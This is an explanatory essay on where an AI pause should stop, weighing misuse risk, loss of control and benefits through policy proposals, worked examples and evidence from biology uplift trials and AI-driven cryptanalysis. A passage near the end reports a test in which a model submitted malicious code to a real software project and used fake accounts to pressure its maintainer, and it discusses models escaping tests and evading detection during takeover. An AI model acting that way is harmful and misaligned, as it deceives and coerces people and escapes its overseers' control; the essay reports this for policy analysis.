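# Where an AI pause should stop: capability thresholds, misuse risk and benefits

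## What it means to stop AI at a capability level

An AI pause is a halt, for a set time or until some condition is met, on making AI systems more capable. People can keep using existing systems. Supporters disagree about the stopping point, the capability level at which a pause should hold AI. Some would stop below the strongest models that exist now. Others would let development run until AI matches the best human experts, or would halt only briefly, just before superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at almost all cognitive tasks. For any of these plans, a government or company needs a capability threshold, a measurable line such as a test score or an amount of computing power that marks the stopping point or triggers the pause. One objection to a middle level is that it would leave most of the danger from malicious users in place while giving up most of the benefits.

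### The 2023 open letter

The best-known call for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published in March, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. More than 31,000 people have signed it. The institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from new technology, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange this quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough that any system following them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

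The Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause did not define "more powerful than GPT-4", and Fortune (2023) noted that it contained no method of verification. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using the computing power that goes into a training run as a stand-in for capability. It also conceded that the reforms the institute wanted, including new regulators and an auditing system, would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

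No pause followed, but for about a year no released model overtook GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Judging by the public ranking alone, progress in 2023 would have seemed nearly stalled, although Anthropic must have been training Claude 3 Opus for part of that time. Claude 3 Opus took the lead in February 2024. According to the news site The Decoder, the lead has changed 17 times since, and the median leader has held it for about seven weeks.

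The best AI models are now far beyond GPT-4's level. The top score on the index rose from 122 for GPT-4 to 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, according to a chart by Globaia. (Epoch AI refits the index as it adds models, so older scores move by a few points.) Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and nobody can then recall, have also passed GPT-4. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scores about 153 in Epoch's data.

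### What stops, for how long, and for whom

The 2023 letter was about halting development. The institute wrote in its FAQ that it was not seeking a ban on systems already on the market or on AI research in general. It wanted researchers to spend the time making existing systems more accurate, transparent and robust. In a halt on deployment, a company finishes a model but withholds it from customers. It may still use the model internally, including to build the next one.

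Neither kind of halt does much about models already in circulation. Epoch AI estimates that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 can run models as capable as the world's best were 6 to 12 months earlier. Small models tend to be tuned to benchmark tests, so the practical lag is probably somewhat longer. Development is also hard to stop by limiting large training runs, because researchers keep finding ways to get a more capable model out of the same computing power.

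A pause can end on a set date or when a condition is met. A fixed term such as six months is easy to check, but it runs out whether or not anyone has finished the safety work. The Future of Life Institute's later petition, the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), sets a condition instead. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Such a condition ties the pause to its purpose, but people can argue for years about whether it has been met.

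Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote an essay on the subject in a personal capacity, rejects the idea of a single pause in favor of something closer to a series of checkpoints. Developers would have to meet a safety standard at each new level of capability before going on, and regulators would need a working procedure for letting them proceed as well as for stopping them. He is wary of conditions as demanding as formal proof or near-total consensus, because waiting also has downsides.

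Pauses also differ in who takes part. A single company can slow down without anyone's agreement. If it is ahead, it can use its lead to do safety work, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", but only for as long as the lead lasts. If it is not ahead, it drops out of the race while other companies continue to create the risk it was trying to avoid. A national law can bind every company in one country but leaves out foreign competitors, so the most ambitious proposals are international. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends a scenario in which action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

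Carlsmith disputes the common description of the international problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if a rival does, and 10% if both hold back. If the rival is racing, you have reason to race too, because winning lowers the risk from 60% to 50% and you would rather win. If the rival is holding back, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and few advantages are worth that. Both racing and both holding back are therefore stable outcomes, and each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

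The figures are invented, and the argument depends heavily on them. It also holds only if both governments believe in the danger. A government that thinks the risk of extinction is negligible will race regardless and, as Carlsmith acknowledges, would not even want an agreement under which everyone slowed down.

### The ladder of levels

The image of a ladder has been in use since at least the boardroom dispute at OpenAI in late 2023, after which Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, described a "capability ladder" to Gardels, in *When To Stop AI*. Four rungs cover most of the proposals:

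- Today's models, meaning the strongest that exist at a given date. In December 2026 these include Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.
- Top human experts. AI at this level does as well as the best people in a field.
- AGI, or artificial general intelligence: AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks.
- Superintelligence.

The middle two rungs overlap. An AI could equal the best specialists in several fields and still fail at ordinary office work, so it would reach the experts' rung without being AGI. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses a much stricter standard. Its "top-human-expert-dominating AI" is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which puts it at AGI or above. Definitions of "AGI" also vary. The Future of Life Institute's FAQ describes it as competitive with humanity's best at almost any task, while Benjamin Todd's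 *Do we already have AGI?* (2026) takes the common meaning to be an AI more generally capable than skilled humans at most cognitive tasks. Going from "skilled" to "best" could take a year or more of development.

The AI Futures Project roughly defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds the best human by at least twice the gap between the best human and the median professional, across virtually all cognitive tasks. If the median professional is at 0 and the best human at 1, superintelligence begins at 3. This gives the term a definite meaning, but nobody has a way to measure ability in those units.

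Two more of the project's milestones concern AI research itself. An "automated coder" can replace all the programmers at an AI company, and a "superhuman AI researcher" can replace all its researchers. They matter because AI would then be doing the work of improving AI, and the upper rungs might arrive close together. The project's simulations range from superintelligence arriving a few months after the superhuman researcher to progress fizzling out until more computing power becomes available. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, gave a 30% chance of getting from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60% chance of doing so in under three years. These figures are judgments made on top of a model, and many of the model's inputs are also guesses. If the fast cases are right, a plan to stop between the experts' rung and superintelligence would have to be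 carried out within months.

### Why the rungs are blurred

AI systems have improved unevenly, so their capabilities are hard to place on a single scale. They beat specialists on written science exams but make mistakes that no competent assistant would make. Ethan Mollick, quoted in Willison (2025), called the models of early 2025 a "Jagged AGI", superhuman in enough areas to change how people work but unreliable enough that it often takes an expert to tell which areas those are.

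The models of 2026 are far stronger, but their abilities are still uneven. Todd, discussing Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, finds AI superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others, and concludes that it is not yet AGI. An index that combines many tests into one number hides this unevenness. Two models with quite different strengths can have the same score on Epoch's index, and a threshold set on the index would not distinguish between them.

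The main trouble with "human-level" as a place to stop, raised as an objection to the term in the online discussion *Taboo “human-level intelligence”*, is that it suggests a single kind of ability with a point at which everything changes, though that point is not decisive. Machines can also get the same result as people in a different way. Chess programs beat the world champion by searching enormous numbers of positions, while grandmasters still had the better feel for the game. Similarly, an AI might be able to do serious damage while lacking many abilities that every adult has. A reply in the same discussion defends the term for hypothetical cases, as a name for systems neither obviously below people nor obviously above them, and grants that no such system may ever exist.

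Todd has a better defence of the human level as a threshold. AI with narrower abilities than a person remains a tool that makes its users more productive, Todd argues, so reaching the human level changes how AI affects work. That seems right about the economy, but it applies poorly to danger, where a single ability, such as breaking into computer networks, can matter a great deal on its own.

Capability levels are also hard to measure. The Stanford computer scientist Amelia Hardy told Science News, in *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, that every available test of AI ability is flawed. Whether a model has reached a given level can also depend on how much money the tester spends. On one set of puzzles, OpenAI's o3 model cost about $30 per task in its efficient mode and up to $3,000 in another.

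Some people would instead set the limit by type of system. Schmidt's red lines concern particular abilities, including recursive self-improvement and AI that sets its own goals. Carlsmith also thinks a one-dimensional notion of capability is misleading. He cites Anthony Aguirre's 2025 proposal to give up only systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and to keep building "tool AI" without that combination. Carlsmith doubts that these tools would deliver as many of the benefits as Aguirre hopes.

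### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse risk is the expected harm from people who deliberately use AI to do damage, for example in cyberattacks or with biological weapons. It depends on uplift (how much better a person does at a harmful task with AI than without it), who can access the model, and safeguards such as refusals and monitoring. Loss of control means AI systems acting against human wishes in ways that people can no longer correct, even if no user intends harm. The 2023 letter listed loss of control as a concern, and the FAQ added malicious actors.

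Misuse and loss of control can become dangers at different capability levels. Researchers showed in 2022 that a model built to design medicines could also design new biochemical weapons, an example the FAQ cites. That model was far from AGI and could not have escaped human control. Loss of control becomes a serious risk with systems that pursue goals on their own over long periods, and the worst cases, which Carlsmith writes about, involve superintelligence.

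Misuse and loss of control also respond to different kinds of halt. A company that withholds a finished model from the public sharply reduces the number of people who could misuse it, but does much less about loss of control, which could begin inside the company. Halting development does more about loss of control because it prevents the more dangerous successor, but it leaves current models with whoever already has them, including people with bad intentions.

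For this reason misuse counts against waiting, as in Carlsmith's calculation. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. He puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1%. Assuming safe superintelligence would end both risks, another year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on the weight given to people now alive relative to future generations. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily achieve that reduction for at least some years.

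Suppose AI makes engineered pandemics easier, and the 0.1% becomes 1%. On the measure that counts only humanity's survival, each year of delay then has to add ten times as much safety to break even. Carlsmith notes that this is an argument for pausing earlier, if there is a pause, before AI has spread the relevant skills. But he also wants the time to go largely into safety research on real AI systems, with AI doing much of the work. More capable systems would do more of it, which is a reason to pause later. Somebody whose main worry is engineered pandemics could reasonably want to stop several capability levels lower than somebody whose main worry is superintelligence.

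## Would a middle stopping point keep the misuse and lose the benefits?

The objection to stopping in the middle rests on two guesses. The first is that misuse risk rises early and then levels off, because a model only has to be good enough to help somebody break into a network or make a weapon. The second is that most benefits come late, from AI that can cure diseases or run whole research programmes. If both are right, a government that halts AI around the level of top human experts would get almost all the harm from misuse but only a small part of the benefits.

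### Who has argued it

Nobody seems to have defended the whole claim in print. The closest argument for the misuse half is in *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models … Don't Include Open Source AI*, a 2025 essay about *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario from the same year. The essay accepts that a slowdown could make loss of control less likely inside the leading labs. But it argues that dangers that need less capable AI, such as AI-assisted biological weapons and combat drones, might "actually increase dramatically", because the world would wait longer for "the superintelligent AI policeman". On this account, misuse is highest at intermediate capabilities and falls at the most advanced ones, which makes a stronger case against stopping in the middle than if misuse only levelled off.

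The blogger felipecalerof's June 2026 post, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, raises a related worry about moving slowly through a "critical window", the range of capability just short of real danger, where preparation does the most good. Time in the window helps safety research, but it also gives thieves longer to steal a model's weights and lets dangerous abilities spread beyond the leading companies. Staying there without doing useful work could therefore do more harm than good.

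The closest argument for the claim that a middle stopping point would lose the benefits comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as summarised by Carlsmith. Bostrom (2026) counts only the interests of people alive now and assumes that safe superintelligence would greatly lengthen and improve their lives. Each year of delay then means that a great many of them miss their chance at it, so he concludes that a slowdown of more than a few years is rarely worthwhile. His argument requires the benefits of superintelligence to be enormous, but it does not require the benefits of mid-level AI to be small, as the claim about a middle stopping point does.

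### Two worked examples

Suppose a pause could stop at one of three points: early (about today's strongest models), middle (about the level of top human experts) or top (superintelligence). For each point, M is the harm people do in a year by deliberately misusing AI of that level, B is the year's benefit, and L is the expected harm from loss of control, meaning its probability multiplied by how bad it would be. All three use the same made-up unit, and the net value of a stopping point is B − M − L. The numbers below are only illustrations, since nobody has measured these quantities.

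In the first example the claim is true:

| | Early | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse harm (M) | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Benefit (B) | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| Loss-of-control cost (L) | 0 | 5 | 95 |
| Net value | 4 | 16 | −5 |

In this example, stopping in the middle keeps 90% of the misuse and only 30% of the benefits, but it is still the best of the three options. The claim that a middle stopping point keeps the misuse and loses the benefits is a comparison with the top, where the 100 units of benefit come with 95 units of expected catastrophe.

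The second example changes two things. Early AI is now much less useful to criminals, and middle AI is only slightly more useful to everyone else than early AI:

| | Early | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse harm (M) | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Benefit (B) | 10 | 12 | 100 |
| Loss-of-control cost (L) | 0 | 5 | 95 |
| Net value | 9 | −2 | −5 |

In the second table, the middle still keeps 90% of the misuse, but stopping early is now best. The fall in the middle's share of the benefits from 30% to 12% is not the reason. If B is 25, 30 and 100 and the rest of the second table is unchanged, the middle keeps 90% of the misuse and 30% of the benefits, as in the first example, but stopping early is still worth more than stopping in the middle (24 against 16).

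Whether to stop in the middle depends on what each step adds. In the first example, going from early to middle adds 20 units of benefit, 3 of misuse and 5 of loss-of-control harm, a net gain of 12. In the second, it adds 2 units of benefit, 8 of misuse and 5 of loss-of-control harm, a net loss of 11. Someone who wants to stop in the middle has to show that this step adds more benefit than harm and that the next one does not. The shares of benefit and misuse can't be used to establish either point.

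The claim is a good argument against the middle only when L at the top is low. In the first example, the top overtakes the middle once its loss-of-control cost falls below 74. Misuse matters much less to this comparison. Even if superintelligence abolished misuse altogether, as in the essay's hope for an AI policeman, the top would improve only from −5 to 5. So a person who rejects a middle stop because it "keeps the misuse" probably also thinks superintelligence is fairly safe, and their objection depends mostly on that second belief.

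### What would make the claim fail

Whether misuse levels off depends on what would-be attackers lack. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares each attacker to someone partway up a ladder. Some rungs are there from the start, AI supplies others, and the missing ones are abilities or resources the attacker still has to find. Suppose a group has AI that can explain every step of making a pathogen, but is short of laboratory space and people with hands-on experience. AI that explains the steps better would add almost nothing, so misuse would level off. If more capable AI could also run the laboratory, misuse would start rising again.

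In the comments under the essay on open models, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gave a different reason to expect a plateau. *AI 2027* includes no engineered pandemics up to 2027, partly because open-weight models of that period are not good enough to do all the work of building a pandemic virus, and partly because few groups want to build one. He said he would become much more worried if someone could show him, for example, ten groups that wanted to build one and lacked only the know-how that AI could provide.

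A shortage of attackers limits how often misuse happens, though, and doesn't necessarily limit how bad each case could be. The essay points out that in the *AI 2027* story, a model in early 2028 can offer plans for "mirror life", an organism made of mirror-image molecules that would probably destroy the biosphere. If open-weight models trail by a year, anyone could have those plans in 2029. Then M at the top would be far above 10, and a middle stopping point would keep a small share of the misuse.

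Kokotajlo's answer was that by then an army of superintelligent systems would probably find the terrorists first, or know how to limit the damage if they did not, though he said he was not confident. His answer relies on defences improving with AI. If only superintelligence can protect people, the middle is the most exposed place to stop. But if AI at the middle level is already good at finding software flaws, screening orders for dangerous DNA and speeding up vaccines, M in the middle could be much lower than 9 and keep falling during the pause. Carlsmith makes a similar point about background risk in general: a slowdown is easier to justify if people can use weaker AI tools to make the world safer in the meantime. He also expects some of the years after safe superintelligence arrives to be dangerous, so its protection may be slow to take effect.

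The second guess, that benefits come late, is weak if slow adoption causes the delay. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo says that freezing AI at today's capabilities would still bring a change on the scale of the internet over 20 years. Companies need years to reorganise around a new tool, so B at a fixed level keeps growing long after development stops. Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human*, similarly expects "huge utility" from narrow systems and from general systems at human but not superhuman level. Carlsmith's doubts about Aguirre's plan are the main reason for caution, and evidence on the benefits of existing models is still limited.

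*Many Benefits of AGI Could Still Be Realized In A Pause* (2026) makes the bolder argument that a pause need not hold AI at any single level. An AI's strengths depend heavily on the data and training tasks that companies pay for. A government could forbid only the work that leads to recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI), such as automated AI research and chip design, and leave biology, mathematics and materials science alone. Money and chips that now go into self-improvement might then move to those fields, and scientific progress could speed up for a while. The essay guesses that spending a frontier model's whole budget on biology would make it 10 to 100 times better at biology, with little chance that it would learn to improve itself.

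In the examples, this plan would keep B high and L low. It would not lower M and might raise it, since a bioterrorist would also want a model that is superb at biology. The essay replies that every technology carries similar dangers, that Google search also made knowledge of biological weapons easier to find, and that existing laws and institutions can probably cope. This is the least convincing part of the argument, because search engines did not make anyone 10 to 100 times better at biology, and the comparison fails if the essay's guess for AI is anywhere near right. The essay is more candid about the difficulty of enforcement. Inspectors would have to check which data and training tasks go into each large model, and companies would argue that AI research tasks help with biology too. But AI companies could stay in business, which removes one of their strongest reasons to cheat.

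Finally, safeguards could make the claim false. A company that uses them well and offers its strongest model only to vetted customers might cut M in the middle from 9 to 3. The middle in the first example would then be worth 22 and keep 30% of the misuse.

Open-weight models limit how long a pause can rely on safeguards. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, open models trail closed ones by four to eight months. If a pause holds the leading companies at one level but leaves open-weight developers free to reach it, models of that level will be available without any safeguards within a year. A pause that relies on safeguards therefore probably needs a lower limit for open-weight models.

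### The length of the pause

The examples cover a single year. Over a longer pause, M and B recur every year, but loss of control has two parts. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) separates state risk from step risk. State risk builds up for as long as the world remains vulnerable, like the risk of an asteroid strike. Step risk comes from a particular event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. A pause postpones the next step, but state risk keeps building up in the meantime. Misuse is almost entirely a state risk, since people can keep misusing a model for as long as they have it.

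Let S be the yearly loss-of-control risk of having AI at some level, and P the one-time risk of getting there. Stopping at that level for T years is then worth T × (B − M − S) − P. In the first example, the middle level has 5 units of loss-of-control risk. Over ten years, stopping there is worth 205 if all 5 units are step risk (P) and 160 if they are all state risk (S). Stopping early is worth 40, so the split hardly affects the comparison.

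The division matters a great deal for the top. If all 95 units are counted only once, the top overtakes the middle in the second year, by 85 to 37, but that calculation wrongly holds P fixed. A catastrophe would also cancel the benefits of every later year, so P has to grow with the number of years in the sum. How much it grows depends on how much one values humanity's future, which is why Bostrom, counting only people alive today, accepts much less delay than Carlsmith does.

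In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan works out the trade-off month by month for loss of control. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's figures, in which going from automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan is clear that these figures are judgments, not estimates. State risk is about 0.2% a month at the start. By the end, without any safety research, it would be so high that catastrophe would come after 11 days on average.

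In Gan's model, a month of pause is worthwhile if safety research during that month removes more future risk than the month itself adds. Early on, it easily does. The value of an extra month then falls steadily and turns negative just before month 16, when the existing AI is already dangerous and little development remains that new safety knowledge could make safer. Gan also tries a case in which safety research becomes three times as productive as AI improves, and half of what researchers learned on the weakest AI is useless for the strongest. The best time to start a 12-month pause then moves from the very start to month 9, but waiting until then only lowers the chance of catastrophe to 27%, compared with 30% for pausing at once.

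Gan's model leaves out misuse. Including it would make the best wait shorter, because misuse would continue during each month of waiting, and the research that aligns a model does little to stop a criminal from using it. The effect would be smaller if the pause also gave defenders time to catch up.

Economists have used similar reasoning to argue that standing still can be the dangerous choice. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that once any risky technology exists, the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may be high, because growth brings protective inventions and makes people richer and so more willing to pay for safety. Their 2024 version adds that faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level, which supports hurrying through the middle. However, the 2024 result concerns speeding up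 all technology together, and it can fail when acceleration itself adds to the risk, as people who want an AI pause believe it does with AI.

A long pause can also be more dangerous to end. While a rule holds models at one level, chips and algorithms keep improving, and the unused potential builds up into an "overhang". felipecalerof argues that a six-month pause well before the critical window gains no time inside it, because development catches up afterwards. felipecalerof also argues that a growing overhang makes a limit harder to enforce, since more countries and companies become able to break it.

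*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research organisation Forethought, quantifies this for Plan A, the US-Chinese deal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. The deal holds back software from about 2030 but lets computing power grow roughly 100-fold by 2033 and 100-fold again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion (rapid growth once AI does the work of improving AI) about five times faster. On that estimate, if the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would run 25 times faster than without a deal. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would run about 600 times faster, so a year's progress might take a day. Forethought thinks this matters little to someone who already expects near-certain extinction but a lot to someone who puts the risk at 10%, because the plan could create a fast explosion where there would otherwise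 have been none. Both L and M can therefore get worse at a fixed level, depending on what else the pause allows to grow.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft treaty but does not recommend a length for the pause. It says a pause of about five years might reduce risk substantially compared with the current race, but might still be too short. It leaves world leaders to weigh the risks and benefits of different lengths.

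### Can misuse be separated from takeover?

All of this assumes a middle range in which AI is dangerous in the wrong hands but not yet dangerous on its own. In September 2023, two participants in the *AI pause debate* on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about whether such a range exists. *Aim for conditional pauses*, posted anonymously by AnonResearcherMajorAILab, recommended halting only when a test shows that a model has dangerous abilities. David Manheim, who had written two of the debate's other posts, wanted a ban on very large models until governments had built a system to regulate them. The two argued in the comments under the anonymous post.

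Manheim thought misuse was the more urgent danger and a reason to act at once, since treaties take years to negotiate. The anonymous researcher replied that in that case a blanket ban made even less sense, because it is much easier to find out whether a model can be misused than whether it is misaligned (has goals its developers did not intend). The researcher suggested banning only the models that pose a serious misuse risk.

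In Manheim's view, a general AI system powerful enough for serious misuse is also powerful enough to risk a takeoff, meaning AI that improves too fast for people to control. He thought misuse risk and general capability were the same thing, rather than two things that happened to grow together.

The researcher gave two reasons to expect that AI could help criminals cause harm before it could take over. An AI working for a criminal can reason openly about how to cause harm, while an AI acting against everyone has to avoid detection. The criminal's AI also has a human partner for the parts it cannot do, such as getting a pathogen made and released. Taking over without either advantage should require considerably more ability. The researcher granted that both capabilities might arrive together but doubted it, and noted that Manheim himself had described takeoff as the longer-term concern.

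Events since then support the researcher's view of the order in which the dangers arrive. AISI reports that models now beat PhD-level experts at answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. In 2025 they began to complete hacking tasks that normally require a specialist with ten years' experience. AI has not taken over, so the two thresholds did not coincide. But a model that does well on these tests may not be able to help someone carry out an attack, so the gap between the thresholds may turn out narrower than the results suggest.

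Manheim was closer to the truth on the practical question. Testers can measure skill in biology or hacking separately, as the researcher said, but the systems with these skills are the leading general-purpose models, which people also use to write software and summarise documents. A law in 2025 against every model with expert-level biology would have banned those leading models, which amounts to a pause. Regulators can test for the two dangers separately, but they can't ban the abilities that allow misuse without banning the whole model, unless safeguards can remove those abilities and leave the rest.

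The gap between the dangers of misuse and loss of control has also narrowed. In a July 2026 test by AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, an August 2026 post, includes a warning from a commentator called vogel against treating such incidents as evidence both of what a hacker could do with a model and of the model's own goals. A model that breaks out of a test does show what a hacker could do with it, but it doesn't necessarily have dangerous goals, and some observers compare the behaviour to addiction more than to deep misalignment. Still, an AI would need the same skills to escape from its developers, so a stop late enough to permit expert hacking may leave less margin against loss of control than the researcher's argument implied in 2023.

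## How much misuse the models of 2026 make possible

The worked examples used made-up figures for misuse, but researchers have evidence about how much people could misuse the models they would still have if a pause began in December 2026. The evidence on biological weapons comes mainly from tests and trials, while the evidence on hacking also comes from records of real attacks.

### What the biology trials measured

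An uplift trial compares how well people with access to AI and people with only the internet do the same tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a trial in which people with little background in biology worked through eight sets of questions and computer-based tasks, several of them about viruses. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions over two months. Another 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, did the longer coding tasks, usually one each. People with AI were about four times as accurate as people without it. They also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores, but did worse than the AI models alone.

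Results in a real laboratory are much less dramatic. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly divided 153 people with minimal lab experience into two groups. The 77 people in one group could use the best models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters, while the other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus involved does not cause disease. The researchers gave them safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it.

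Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three central tasks. AI did seem to help with some parts. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

So few people finished that the trial cannot rule out a sizeable effect. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 times, meaning AI got in the way, to 2.62 times. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into virologists, but weak evidence that they made no difference. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller comparison with ten staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory. People with AI also did somewhat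 better, but chance could easily explain the gap.

Models that excel on written tests help beginners little in the lab. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and had a researcher on the 153-person trial. But a written question already contains the details that matter, while a beginner in the lab has to notice that something has gone wrong and work out which details to give the model. Much of the skill is also manual, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model.

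The models also made mistakes that beginners could not catch. In the DNA assembly task, they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI placed their first orders sooner than those without it but were no more likely to order the right things. Over the eight weeks, they came to see AI as less helpful, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

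An expert would have caught many of these mistakes, so trials of beginners may miss the people who matter most. On the CSIS ladder, someone with a biology degree and lab access already has the practical rungs and may lack only some knowledge. When Anthropic set planning tasks for 33 PhD-level biologists in 2026, those with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1 and those with only the internet averaged 0.37, though none of the plans was fully workable. Nobody seems to have published a trial of how much AI helps trained biologists in a real lab.

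The models have also improved since these trials. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out in September, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic thought, but was not certain, that it could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon.

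The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's results for the November model. Two groups of 16 people did research exercises, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare-earth metals, and 27 of the 32 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the AI. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without AI would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overrated small variations on existing work. thezvi agrees that the model falls short of Anthropic's next danger level, but complains that the company has not made clear what score would reach it.

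AI models of late 2026 save skilled people weeks of reading and computation. It is not yet known whether they could enable a beginner to do the lab work, and repeating the 153-person trial with a current model would do the most to answer that.

### Breaking codes

The evidence on hacking shows much more clearly what models can do. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports two attacks that Claude Mythos Preview worked out largely by itself. One was against HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which is a way of proving that a message or website is genuine. The US government was considering HAWK as a standard, and experts had already reviewed it for two years. Working with one researcher who did not specialize in that kind of cryptography, the model took about 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000, to cut the expected work of breaking HAWK's smallest version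 from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break.

The other attack was on a weakened form of AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's internet traffic. Cryptographers study the weakened form to learn about the full one. The new attack was 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one but still far too slow to use. Neither result affects any system in operation. Anthropic writes that a year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers, and it warns against assuming that their abilities will level off here.

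The AES work also shows how much a model's measured ability depends on the person using it. At first Claude wrote that there was nothing easy to find, because AES is the most studied cipher of its kind. The researcher replied that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and need a push. Within days, and with only a few more short messages, the same model had found the main idea behind the attack. During a pause, people would keep learning how to get more out of existing models, so misuse risk could be higher than today's tests suggest.

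Later findings are more worrying. In a joint statement in December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said that while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses do not immediately threaten the public or affect the newer US standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies have told the US government, are keeping their methods secret, and plan to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027 instead of over several years.

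A pause would not remove these weaknesses, which are in the underlying mathematics. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend this research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies argue that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and they are probably right about adversaries with strong models of their own. But a pause that also bound those adversaries would give everyone else more time for the only real remedy, replacing the old cryptography. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026) in July, thought AI was acquiring this skill at a good time because the world was already moving to new algorithms.

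### Why so few software flaws lead to attacks

Most hacking relies on mistakes in ordinary software. Each reported flaw gets a number, called a CVE, in a public register. By 13 November 2026 the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs for the year, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), while another count gives 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck thinks AI explains most of the increase. Yet Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports that attackers use only about 1.4% of the flaws, a share that has stayed stable.

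A stable share of a doubled total still means twice as many flaws in criminal use. By mid-November VulnCheck had added 1,363 flaws to its list of those that attackers have exploited, 54% more than the 884 that Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) reports for all of 2025. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a shorter list that shows a much smaller rise, from 245 to 283, or 16%, according to NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026).

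The 1.4% is also unreliable. More organisations can now issue CVEs, so the register can grow without any software becoming less safe. For this reason Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, never divides the number of exploited flaws by the number in the register.

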